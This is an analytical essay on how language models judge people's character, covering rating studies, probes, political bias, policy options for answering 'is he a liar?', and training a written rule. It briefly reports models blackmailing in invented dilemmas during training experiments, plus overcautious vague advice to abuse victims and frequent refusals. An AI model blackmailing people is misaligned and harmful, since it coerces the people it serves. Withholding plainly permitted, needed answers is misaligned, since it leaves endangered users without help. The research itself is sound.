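The published rules allow several answers to "Is he a dishonest person?", so only tests can show how models respond. Most researchers describe an invented person and ask a model for a rating, which differs from a conversation about a user's boyfriend. A few have studied what models write about real politicians.

### Rating a doctor who reports fraud

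Wu and Dreher gave five models the story of the doctor who discovers a colleague's fraudulent billing, and compared their answers with ratings that other researchers had collected from people. In different versions, the doctor either kept quiet or told the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Each model rated how far it agreed that the doctor was honest, kind, loyal and so on, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The table gives the average over 16 such traits, based on 200 answers per model for each version, next to the ratings of the larger group of 742 people.

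| Rater | Kept quiet | Told compliance department | Told authorities | Told newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.64 | 4.07 | 3.87 | 2.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.08 | 4.66 | 4.66 | 4.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.46 | 5.02 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 4.39 | 4.29 | 3.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.04 | 5.08 | 5.12 | 4.56 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.27 | 4.87 | 4.88 | 4.52 |

People and models both gave higher ratings to a doctor who told the compliance department than to one who kept quiet. They differed most over the doctor who went to a newspaper. People gave that doctor an average rating of 2.83, below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, which means they tended to disagree that the doctor had the good traits. Every model's rating was above the midpoint. Gemini, however, rated the silent doctor well below the human average.

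The models also attributed better motives to the doctor than people did. Averaged over all versions, they rated the doctor's wish to help others 1.13 points higher and the wish to harm others 1.07 points lower. In four of the five models, suspected hostility was also less closely linked to a low character rating than in people.

Wu and Dreher told each model to answer as a member of the German public of a given age and sex, so the ratings may partly be guesses about what such a person would say. The role's details seem to have mattered little, since a 16-year difference in the imaginary rater's age changed ratings by at most 0.22 points. Their use of only one story is a larger limitation, because people may disagree about whistleblowers for reasons that don't apply to a boyfriend with a debt.

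### Do models hide their suspicions?

Newer models also rate people's motives kindly. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave the same story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in October 2026. When the doctor reported the fraud, all four rated the wish to help others higher than people did (by 0.59 to 1.59 points) and the wish to harm others lower (by 0.08 to 1.71 points).

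A model may give the doctor a low malice rating because it registers little malice, or it may register more than its rating shows, perhaps because its training discouraged accusations. To find out which, Wu and Shi examined Gemma 4 12B, a model whose internal workings researchers can inspect.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it processes it. A probe is a simple formula, trained on examples, that estimates one property of the text from those numbers. Wu and Shi trained a probe for each of four motives, using 70 everyday events. They wrote four versions of each event, which differed only in why the person acted. They then put the probe's reading and Gemma's own rating on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. These are the results for a doctor who told the compliance department:

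| Motive | Probe's reading | Gemma's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For the two unflattering motives, the differences are small and could be due to chance, so there is no sign of a hidden suspicion. For the two flattering motives, the rating is much higher than the reading. Gemma even rated this doctor higher for duty than it rated people who were explicitly described as acting from duty. The results were similar when the doctor told the authorities.

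Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's internal numbers directly. Pushing them towards "wish to harm" raised Gemma's rating of that motive to the human level, which suggests that the probe had found something the model uses. But the same push raised the rating for concern for others, which was already too high, so no single adjustment made Gemma rate all four motives as people do.

A probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so a low reading doesn't prove that Gemma detected no malice. Claude's ratings are similar but could have a different cause. Researchers outside Anthropic can't run the same test on Claude because its internal numbers aren't public.

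### What changes when the story supplies a grudge

Wu and Shi also compared explanations people gave in their own words with Gemma's. This time the story was about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers. Depending on what Stephan did next, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's.

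When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against the colleagues, the share rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added a sentence about him moving an armchair, it stayed at 7% or less. Gemma can therefore attribute malice readily, but it rarely does unless the story gives a reason.

An angry partner's message may well contain such a reason. If the girlfriend mentions that her boyfriend has resented her since her promotion, a model may attribute the hidden debt to spite when it would otherwise have attributed it to shame. She may be right about the resentment, but the model has only her word for it. Wu and Shi had no human answers to the version with the grudge, so it is unclear whether people would have changed their explanations as much.

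### Combining several acts into one judgement

Zhang and colleagues tested how ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, combine a person's acts when judging character. The models made 29,134 choices about which of two people was morally better.

Zhang and colleagues turned these choices into Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess players. Every act starts at 1,000 points, and the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, taking more if the win was unexpected. They rated single acts first, and then 160 people who had each done two acts.

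The sum of the ratings of a person's two acts accounted for 73% of the variance in the person's own rating. But extreme acts counted for more than addition would predict. On the scale Zhang and colleagues used to sort the acts, running into a burning building to save a stranger is an extreme virtue, returning a lost wallet is a minor one, and punching a friend during an argument is a minor wrong. People with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong had almost the same total as people with two minor virtues (2,119 and 2,120 on average). Yet all ten models rated the first group higher, by an average of 35 points.

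Under the standard Elo formula, someone with a 35-point lead should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−35/400)) ≈ 0.55

or 55%, where 50% would mean no preference. The effect is therefore small, though it was consistent. It suggests that one dramatic story about a person may affect a model's judgement slightly more than it should if the acts simply added up. Whether that is a mistake is debatable, because an extreme act may really reveal more about someone than two ordinary ones.

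The models also agreed with one another more than people did. Zhang and colleagues gave 25 people five of these comparisons, each between someone with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong and someone with two minor virtues. No more than 72% of the people agreed on any comparison, but the ratings of all ten models favoured the same person each time. A user who asks a second assistant about a close case may therefore get the same answer because the models share a tendency, and mistake it for independent confirmation.

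The models had to choose between people described in a sentence or two, with no option to declare a tie or request more information. Two acts are also too few to show whether a model adds up a person's acts or averages them. The difference would matter for someone with a long record. If a model averages, a tenth small kindness could lower the rating of a person who had once done something heroic.

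### Do models blame the person or the circumstances?

Judging someone fairly also requires allowing for the situation. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to hit. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows but chooses that building anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The model must assign each of the three high, medium, low or no blame for the workers' injuries.

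The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as human experts 58% of the time. Yu and colleagues had kept only questions on which two psychology experts independently agreed, so models disagree with experts even on cases where the experts agree with each other. Models did somewhat better at ranking the people in a story from most to least blameworthy. They may recognise that the platoon leader is more to blame than the general, for example, but disagree with the experts about how much blame the general deserves.

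Yu and colleagues also used probes on five small open models to look for five things people consider when assigning blame. The probes could most easily detect whether someone acted intentionally and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm. Changing the models' internal numbers for these two also affected blame most consistently, while changing the numbers for whether the person could have prevented the harm affected it least consistently. The five models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. If it does, larger models may make too little allowance for people who had no good options.

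*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including the fundamental attribution error. Each model answered pairs of questions that differed only in a detail meant to trigger one of the biases. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the detail made no difference. GPT-4o scored 0.18 for the fundamental attribution error. In the most common form of the score, answering 6 to one question and 5 to the other on a seven-point scale would give about 0.17. GPT-4o scored much higher for some other biases, such as 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by a number mentioned beforehand. The questions were about managers' decisions, and the model is now old, so this is weak evidence about how current assistants discuss private life.

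Models can also pay too little attention to the person. In *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit, 2026), Llama 3 classified a tweet linking to shelter for horses threatened by a wildfire as a request for help. When prompted to work out the writer's goal first, it correctly classified the tweet as an offer. The paper found that three older open models gave too little weight to writers' goals in tasks of this kind. Working out why the boyfriend hid the debt before judging him might likewise change a model's answer, though classifying tweets is a much simpler task.

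### Does the explanation depend on who the person is?

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, tested whether models explain success and failure differently for different social groups. They wrote 140,000 prompts about people succeeding or failing at something, such as a programming class, and varied their names, nationality, race, religion and gender. Three main models, Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, had to choose between effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. Raj and colleagues measured how far a model favoured causes inside the person with

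d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that explanation. Suppose a model gives 40% to low effort, 30% to low ability, 20% to a difficult task and 10% to bad luck. Then d = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it mostly holds the person responsible for the failure.

The scores differed between groups, most clearly between men and women. All three models blamed the first person more for failing when a second person had also failed at the same task. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but some of their results don't fit that summary. For instance, the models mostly gave external explanations for white men, and often blamed French and German people for their own failures.

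The prompts rarely contained enough information to establish the true cause, so the scores can show unequal treatment but not which explanation was right. The scores also combine explanations based on effort, such as "she didn't try", with those based on ability, such as "she isn't good at maths". Only the first kind is close to a moral criticism, so the total could hide a moral bias.

### Why a rating may not match a conversation

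A model might rate someone 2 out of 6 for honesty but tell a user that it can't judge the same person from one message. Rating tasks usually require a number, whereas in conversation a model can decline to answer or ask what the person said. A rating is also ambiguous, because a 3 could mean "slightly dishonest" or "no idea".

A questionnaire can also introduce ideas that the model might not raise itself. Wu and Shi asked Gemma to rate statements such as "Dr Bauer wanted to humiliate others", but Gemma almost never mentioned such a motive when it answered in its own words. Small changes to a questionnaire can also affect the results. Liu and colleagues found that reversing the order of two possible answers removed one Llama model's bias against people who described their quarrels.

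Models also often reason before they answer users, but most of the models Wu and Shi tested had to give a number straight away. A user's account is longer and more one-sided than a researcher's story, and the user may argue with the first answer. Ratings are therefore better for comparing models, or one model's treatment of two people, than for predicting what an assistant will tell the girlfriend.

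### Trait words for politicians

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) comes closest to measuring how models attribute moral traits to real people. It asked models how well words such as "honorable" and "corrupt" fit Kamala Harris, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. For every trait, models refused to answer more than 40% of the time. When they answered, they scored Harris high for "compassionate" and "honorable" and low for "corrupt". They scored Trump high for "charismatic", "divisive" and "corrupt", and low for "compassionate".

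Harris and Trump scored about the same for "ethical" and "trustworthy" but differently for "corrupt" and "honorable", which is hard to reconcile. The models may have associated particular words with each candidate, perhaps because those words were common in news coverage, without rating either candidate's character consistently. The refusals add to the uncertainty, because a model that answers only some questions about a candidate may give a different impression from one that answers them all.

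An assistant can avoid giving its own view by reporting what the public thinks, but it may get that wrong. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), models predicted how favourably Americans viewed the two main candidates in 2024. They consistently overestimated Harris's ratings, and their predictions for Trump were lower than his ratings in two polls and higher than in three others. An assistant that only reports public opinion would do better to look up a named poll than to rely on its training.

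### Judging someone without a trait word

Descriptions can convey a judgement of character without stating one. Suppose an assistant summarises the girlfriend's situation in one of these ways:

- "He kept a debt from you and was paying it off on his own."
- "He concealed a debt from you for eight months while you paid half the rent."

Both could be true of the same man. The first suggests a proud man who wanted to spare her the worry, and the second suggests one who took advantage of her. Neither contains a moral trait term, so a ban on such terms would allow both. Adjectives and verbs can also imply a judgement. A senator may be "outspoken" or "inflammatory", and may have "explained" a vote or "tried to justify" it.

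The choice of facts matters most in short answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which examines how a user's identity affects a model's answers, includes sample completions of a sentence about the former US congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. Several mention the investigation into his misuse of campaign funds, while others call him a civil rights leader or activist and don't mention it. One, by Gemma 3 12B, stated that he was currently in prison, although he had left in 2015. A reader could correct that error, but an accurate description that omits important facts is harder to object to. These few examples can't show whether the user's identity caused the differences.

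Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, developed a way to measure the judgements implied in models' descriptions of people. They gave a model a neutral request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from "very negative" to "very positive". Because the first request didn't ask for an opinion, the description was closer to what an ordinary user would see. They repeated this with 19 models and 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages.

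The results varied with the model's country of origin and the language of the request. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The same model could also describe a person more favourably in one language than in another, so two users of one assistant might form different impressions of the same politician.

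Each model rated its own descriptions, which is one weakness of this method. If two models wrote equally favourable texts but one rated more generously, their scores would differ. A favourable description also isn't necessarily a moral judgement, since a writer can admire a general's skill and think him cruel.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) examined what language models from 2024 and earlier wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists, using GPT-4o mini to rate how positive each text was. The chat models tended to write more positively about figures on the left than about those on the right. The difference was much smaller in models that developers hadn't yet trained to hold conversations, which suggests that this training increased it. However, those models also write less coherent text, which is harder to rate. Using one rater makes the scores easier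 to compare, but any political bias in GPT-4o mini would affect all of them.

Models can also favour one side by what they decline to discuss. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) tested 18 models on the policies of Biden and Trump. The models refused more often when asked for the drawbacks of Biden's policies or the benefits of Trump's, and they wrote longer answers when asked for the benefits of Biden's or the drawbacks of Trump's. These answers concerned policies, but the same pattern in answers about conduct would make one politician look better without any false or insulting statements.

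Unequal treatment in these studies can be fair. If more politicians in one group have criminal convictions, accurate descriptions of that group will be more negative on average. To show that a model is biased, researchers would need to give it the same conduct under different names or parties, which is easier with invented politicians than with real ones.

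## How do the candidate policies fare on hard cases?

If the girlfriend asked her sister whether the boyfriend is a liar, the sister might simply say yes. An assistant differs from the sister in four ways: one model answers a very large number of people, it usually hears only one side, it can't investigate, and people may take its words as neutral. Each difference might justify a stricter policy, but some matter far more in one case than in another.

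### How is an assistant different from a friend with an opinion?

Copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistake, so their errors don't cancel out as different friends' errors partly do. If a million people asked a model about their partners, and it wrongly condemned 2% of the partners because they say little, the same mistake would harm 20,000 people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each person who uses it but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

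This argument from scale is strongest for people the same model judges many times, such as a senator thousands of voters ask about. The model probably judges the boyfriend only once, so what matters to him is how often it is wrong. Friends also share biases, such as loyalty to whoever is telling the story, and nobody can correct all of them at once, but a developer can retrain one model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines three objections to letting one algorithm make every decision in a field, and warns against condemning the practice on a quick analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop.

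Because an assistant advises so many people, the harm of saying too little is also multiplied. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) compared advice from four small models with the top-voted human comments on 11,565 posts in a Reddit relationship forum. He counted words about leaving as a share of all words about leaving or staying. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments leaned towards leaving, the share was 0.87 in the top comments and between 0.34 and 0.57 in the models' advice. The models often recognised the problem, but even on 891 posts that all four had classified as involving harm, their share was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the human comments.

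Reddit voters reward blunt advice to leave, and van Nuenen doesn't treat their judgments as correct. Larger models may also behave differently. But a model that gives everyone vague answers also gives them to the few people who are in danger. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should never see an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

A friend asked to judge someone's boyfriend usually hears only one side too, but may have met him. A model has only the written account, and how it is written can change the verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 quarrels from Reddit. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, compared with about 8% when the models judged the same text again. Verdicts that blamed the other person were the most stable, with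 only 8.9% changing when the text changed. These verdicts could still be wrong, because every version relied on the narrator's facts.

An assistant can ask for missing facts, but it may settle on an interpretation before it gets them. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 responses to ambiguous social situations. In 63 of them, the model used words like "maybe" but still organised its answer around one interpretation.

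An assistant can read the lender's letter if the girlfriend uploads it, but it can't phone the boyfriend's sister. A friend could phone her but often doesn't, so the practical difference may be small.

People may also trust an assistant because it has no stake in the quarrel. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) cites several studies in which people judged AI advice on moral matters to be more balanced or empathetic than human advice, though people remain reluctant to give machines moral authority. Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI gossip*, argue that chatbots can gossip as well as make things up. The University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame* gives the example of Kevin Roose, a reporter who wrote about how manipulative chatbots can be and later found that chatbots were calling his work sensational and accusing him of poor ethics. A reader could discount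 the same criticism from a rival reporter, but a chatbot has no obvious motive that would give the reader a reason to discount it.

An AI assistant also has little to lose by being wrong. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects that Anthropic gives Claude a professional's discretion although Claude has no licence that anyone could revoke. The sister has no licence either, but she could lose a good relationship by giving bad advice.

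Some philosophers worry that users will stop making moral judgements for themselves. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, warn that people may adopt moral beliefs from an assistant without adequate reasons for them. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman fear that people will lose practical wisdom if machines make their decisions. Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, replies that machines can't bear responsibility, so people can't hand moral judgement over to them and will have to stay involved.

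Yang's argument is a good reason not to defer to a machine, but people may still do so. *Who's in Charge?* searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for ones in which users left moral judgements to the model. In the more serious cases, the model most often supplied a judgement of someone's character, and users rarely pushed back. The most severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers found no user who had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own, but they could have detected this only if the user had said so in the same conversation.

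### The boyfriend who hid a debt

The girlfriend describes one hidden debt and asks, "Is he a liar?"

| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Flat ban | "Hiding it was wrong, and if he told you he had no debts, he lied. I don't judge people's characters." |
| Report-only policy | "Hiding it was wrong. I don't give my own view of anyone's character, and you haven't told me what others think of him." |
| Act-first default | "Hiding it was wrong, but one debt doesn't show that he's dishonest. Did you ever ask him whether he owed money?" |
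| Free judgement | "I wouldn't call him a liar over this. Has he hidden anything else?" |

All four answers are defensible. The act-first default and free judgement do a little better because under them the assistant explains why the evidence falls short and asks for more. Under the report-only policy, the assistant has nothing to report unless the girlfriend mentions her sister's opinion, and then it can only repeat that opinion.

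Once she describes the six years of lies to her, his employer and his sister, an assistant following either the act-first default or free judgement can say, "Yes, if that's accurate, he's dishonest." Under a flat ban, the assistant can list the lies and predict more of them, but it can't say whether he is dishonest, even though she has given it good evidence. The risk with free judgement is that the assistant may call him dishonest when she has only asked for help with a loan agreement.

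### A partner who threatens and monitors the user

One woman in van Nuenen's collection wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery shop. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. Suppose a woman in her position adds that her husband threatens her, then asks, "Is he an abuser?"

Under a flat ban on judging character, the assistant can still tell a woman who describes a man's threats, "This is abuse, and his threats mean you may be in danger." It can't call him an abuser, but she loses little without that label. The greater risk is that a model trained to avoid labels for people will also avoid the word "abuse".

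The report-only policy allows the same description of his conduct, and the assistant could add, "Specialists call this coercive control." Citing specialists may help someone whose husband keeps telling her she is overreacting. But if she asks about his character, the assistant has to find someone else's judgement of him to report, and perhaps nobody else knows how he treats her.

When a woman asks whether the man who monitors her is abusive, the act-first default permits the assistant to reply, "Yes, he is abusive towards you. Can he read this conversation?" This answers her question without claiming to know how he treats anyone else, and it checks whether his monitoring puts her at risk. The default works here only if its threshold doesn't require a second witness, because often only the victim witnesses the abuse.

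Free judgement could produce the same reply, but it could also produce "He's an abuser and he'll never change, so leave tonight". That is candid but careless, since leaving can be the most dangerous time. An informed person would know that, but a model that has learned to sound candid might not account for it.

### "Am I a bad person?"

A man writes that he spent a year telling his brother he had to work at weekends, so that his brother would visit their mother instead. He asks whether he is a bad person.

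| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Flat ban | "That was unfair to your brother. You could tell him and take the next few weekends. I don't judge people's characters." |
| Report-only policy | "That was unfair to him. You say he calls you selfish, while your wife says you're kind." |
| Act-first default | "That was unfair to him, and you can still put some of it right. It isn't enough to tell me what kind of person you are." |
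| Free judgement | "No. Bad people don't lie awake worrying about this." |

Under the flat ban, the assistant directs him towards repairing the damage, but a distressed person may hear the refusal as a polite yes. Under the act-first default, the assistant avoids this by explaining that there is too little evidence for either verdict. The report-only policy does worst, because the assistant just repeats the two opinions he already had.

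Free judgement offers the most comfort but has the worst reason for it, because it treats worry as a sign of good character, and plenty of people worry about what they have done and then do it again. It may also tend to clear the person asking of blame. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva made models choose from a fixed set of verdicts, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When they gave the models only the story, with no instructions, which is closer to an ordinary conversation, the figure fell to 9.2%, and 21% of the answers contained no verdict.

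### A sitting politician whom critics call racist

Suppose a senator once said that people from a certain country are born criminals, and later apologised. A voter asks, "Is she a racist?"

| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Flat ban | "That remark was racist. She later apologised for it. I don't label people." |
| Report-only policy | "Two civil-rights groups have called her a racist. She denies it, and several colleagues have defended her." |
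| Act-first default | "That remark was racist. One remark and an apology don't settle what she is like, and people also disagree about what the word means." |
| Free judgement | "Yes, I think she is." |

The flat ban gives the voter something to check, and the assistant can apply it equally to both parties. Its weakness is that the assistant still won't answer when a politician has made such remarks for thirty years and never apologised. Under the report-only policy, the assistant can cite published critics and defenders here, but it chooses which ones to mention, and a campaign could make accusations to get assistants to repeat them.

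Under the act-first default, the assistant can explain that some people call a person racist only if she is hostile to a group, while others include anyone who supports policies that harm it. The voter can then apply her own definition. If the senator's record is long enough, the assistant could still conclude that the senator is racist, which many of the senator's supporters would reject.

Free judgement can be right about the thirty-year case, but one model's biased opinion could reach thousands of voters shortly before an election.

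### Stalin and Hitler

"Was Hitler evil?" is an easy question for the act-first default and free judgement. Both allow the assistant to say yes and point to the murder of about six million Jews. If asked whether Stalin was cruel, it can say yes and mention the lists he signed that sent tens of thousands of people to their deaths. The evidence about both men covers decades and includes their own words and orders. The argument from scale is weak here, because the answer would change few people's minds. Free judgement also allows a lazy "yes, he was a monster", but a student would learn nothing from that about how the dictator came to power.

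If a user asks whether Hitler was evil, an assistant following the report-only policy would say, "Historians overwhelmingly regard him as evil." That is accurate, but it sounds as if the assistant has reservations. Under a flat ban, the assistant would say that Hitler was responsible for some of the worst crimes in history, but that it doesn't describe people as evil. The account of his crimes is right, but the refusal to call him evil is bizarre.

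### An employer who wants a score for integrity

An employer uploads forty of an applicant's work messages and asks for an integrity rating from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Flat ban | "I won't rate his integrity. Two messages give different dates for the same project, so you could ask him about that." |
| Report-only policy | "I don't rate integrity myself. His former manager wrote that he was honest with clients." |
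| Act-first default | "These messages come from one job and he hasn't had a chance to explain them, so I can't rate him fairly. You could ask him about the two dates." |
| Free judgement | "6 out of 10. He seems evasive about deadlines." |

The flat ban and the act-first default both give the employer a fact to follow up and the applicant a chance to answer. Under the report-only policy, the assistant would pass on a former manager's grudge as readily as honest praise. Under free judgement, it gives a number that looks precise but rests on almost no evidence. A careful recruiter might refuse to give such a number, but this policy lets the assistant decide whether to refuse.

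An honest applicant is more likely to be rejected everywhere if employers share a model. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of honest applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same honest applicant is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use one model that always makes the same mistake, the chance is 1 in 5. Real systems fall between these extremes, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites evidence that systems built from shared components tend to exclude the same people.

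### Objections and replies

Defenders of a flat ban can admit that it sounds absurd when a user asks about Hitler, but reply that little is lost because nobody needs an assistant's opinion of him. They can add that a rule without exceptions is easy to check and hard to argue around. Anthropic similarly says that rules are predictable and resist manipulation, but can work badly in situations that nobody anticipated. A developer could exempt tyrants from the ban, but would then have to set a threshold for who counts as a tyrant, which a flat ban avoids.

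Refusing to judge anyone's character is also a stance, because it treats "Was Stalin cruel?" as a question that decent people leave open. It also helps people with terrible records more than people with good ones. The best reply is that an assistant can refuse openly and for everyone, as a doctor might decline to discuss any patient's morals, without implying that the answer is unknown. This is persuasive as long as the assistant still describes what the person did, since withholding that too would protect that person.

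A ban on trait words may change less than it seems. If the assistant tells the girlfriend "he has lied to you repeatedly", she will probably conclude that he is a liar, and that conclusion is predictable. Anthropic's honesty rules forbid misleading people through selective emphasis or implication, so avoiding the word "liar" doesn't excuse a one-sided list. But a pattern statement still has an advantage over a label, because she can check each item, notice what is missing, and see that every lie was about money. The assistant can help by including the times he told her the truth.

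Any threshold will cause political arguments. If an assistant needed five racist remarks before it called a politician racist, the politician's supporters would dispute whether some of the remarks counted, and opponents would search for more. Defenders of a threshold can reply that free judgement has one too, but nobody can read it. People can test whether a published threshold is applied evenly by giving the assistant the same record under a different party's name. A developer could also set a higher bar for politicians in office, though critics would say that this protects the powerful.

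The report-only policy lets an assistant spread a judgement without taking responsibility for it. Naming a man's ex-partner as the source of an insult about him doesn't make the insult better evidence, but it does let the user ask what she knew and whether she had a grudge. That works only if the assistant also reports the grounds for her opinion, such as a loan she says he hid.

Free judgement relies on what a candid, informed person would say, but an assistant that has read one message isn't informed. Its supporters can answer that such a person would know this and hold back. They can add that fixed rules produce the uniform caution van Nuenen found, even when the danger is obvious. They might also hope that models which reason before answering will judge more consistently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four early models of this kind, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found that changes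 such as moving the instructions or asking for the explanation first still altered 19.4% of their verdicts. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to test that before relying on their judgement.

### What would a threshold need?

The act-first default depends on its threshold. The table shows what one might require before an assistant agreed that the boyfriend is dishonest.

| Requirement | Would count | Wouldn't count |
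|---|---|---|
| Several independent acts | Lies on separate occasions, years apart | One lie and the lies he told to cover it up |
| Good sources | His own messages, a bank letter, people who haven't compared notes | "Everyone knows what he's like" |
| Varied situations | Lies to his employer, sister and girlfriend | Lies to one person about one subject |
| Evidence of intent | He said "no" when she asked about a debt he knew he had | He forgot an old store card |
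| A purpose that needs the answer | She is deciding whether to take out a mortgage with him | She wants to post the verdict online |

These work better as separate minimums than as points to add up, because thirty lies about money can't make up for having no evidence about the rest of his life. The assistant could still say "he lies to you about money", since a narrower judgement needs less varied evidence. No fixed number of acts would suit every case, because by the earlier calculation three independent lies can be stronger evidence than a long chain of cover-ups.

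Requiring separate acts also guards against current models' tendency to be swayed by vague accusations. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried three ways of pushing models to blame the other person in a quarrel. The most effective was a sentence such as "They've done this kind of thing before", which doesn't say what happened or when. An assistant should therefore ask what happened on each occasion before counting it, and ask about times when the other person could have lied but didn't.

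Good sources are the hardest requirement to meet when judging private people. Even for the six years of lies to three people, the girlfriend is the only source. If the threshold required outside proof, the act-first default would become almost a complete ban on judging private people. A conditional answer such as "if that's accurate, yes" avoids this by letting her decide whether the facts are right, since she was there and the assistant wasn't. It protects the boyfriend less than requiring outside proof would if she is mistaken, so the assistant should also ask how she found out about each lie.

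The purpose of a request matters because it affects the harm a mistake can do. A woman could lose her savings if the assistant won't say what a man's six years of lies suggest about him. If the man's prospective employer uploaded the same account of his lies, he could lose the job because of a wrong answer and might never learn why.

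## How could a policy be trained and checked?

The act-first default is harder to train than a flat ban on certain statements, because the model has to weigh the evidence about a person to tell which answers the rule allows. Developers already train models on written rules, and they may be able to teach this one with similar methods.

### Writing the rule and its examples

A developer might write the rule like this:

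> Judge what people did, and say plainly when it was wrong. Describe repeated conduct as a pattern. Say that someone has a lasting moral trait, good or bad, only if the user asks and the record shows several independent acts in different parts of that person's life. If the record doesn't show this, say what is missing.

OpenAI wants its rules to be clear enough that one reader can answer a realistic prompt and another can recognise whether the answer complies. "Several independent acts" isn't that clear, because two readers may count differently. Sample replies like those in the Model Spec would help, especially for difficult prompts:

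| User's message | Answer that complies | Answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague once presented her slides as his own. "Is he a fraud?" | "Passing off your slides as his was dishonest. One occasion doesn't show what he's usually like." | "There may have been a misunderstanding about who made them." |
| A landlord invented damage to keep four tenants' deposits, and lied to his bank and his business partner. "Is he dishonest?" | "Yes, if those accounts are right." | "I can't judge anyone's character." |
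| Her brother lent her money, and she wants a repayment plan. | The plan | The plan, with a remark that he is clearly a generous man |

None of the bad answers is an insult, because if they all were, as in "yes, he's a fraud", a model could learn to avoid harsh words without learning to weigh evidence.

### From examples to training conversations

A handful of examples isn't enough to train a model, so developers have models write many more. Anthropic uses Claude to produce conversations in which its constitution might be relevant, answers that fit the constitution, and rankings of possible answers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe one such process, which produced conversations about ethical dilemmas. Adapted to the act-first default, it would work roughly as follows:

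1. Give a model the clause and have it invent a situation, such as a woman whose business partner has hidden two invoices from her.
2. Have it draft her message, then revise the message to make it more realistic.
3. Have it answer her under a temporary instruction to follow the rules.
4. Show it the whole conversation beside the clause, and have it rewrite the answer to fit the clause better.
5. Train the new model on her message and the rewritten answer.

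Kutasov and colleagues found that the rewriting in step 4 mattered most. They measured how often a trained model did something seriously wrong, such as blackmail, in invented dilemmas. The rate was about 1% after the full process, 2% without the revision of the user's message and 19% without the rewriting of the answer. Blackmail is very different from calling someone a liar, but the result suggests that a model's first draft can be a poor example of a rule even when the model was told to follow it.

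The reasons given in the answers also mattered. Training on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. The answer about the business partner should therefore explain why two hidden invoices don't show that he is dishonest in general.

It is less clear that the rule itself needs a good justification. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on three versions of the same five rules. One version gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from a duty to favour America. The models behaved similarly whichever version they were trained on. But American interests are an odd reason to be honest, so a more convincing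 reason might have worked better.

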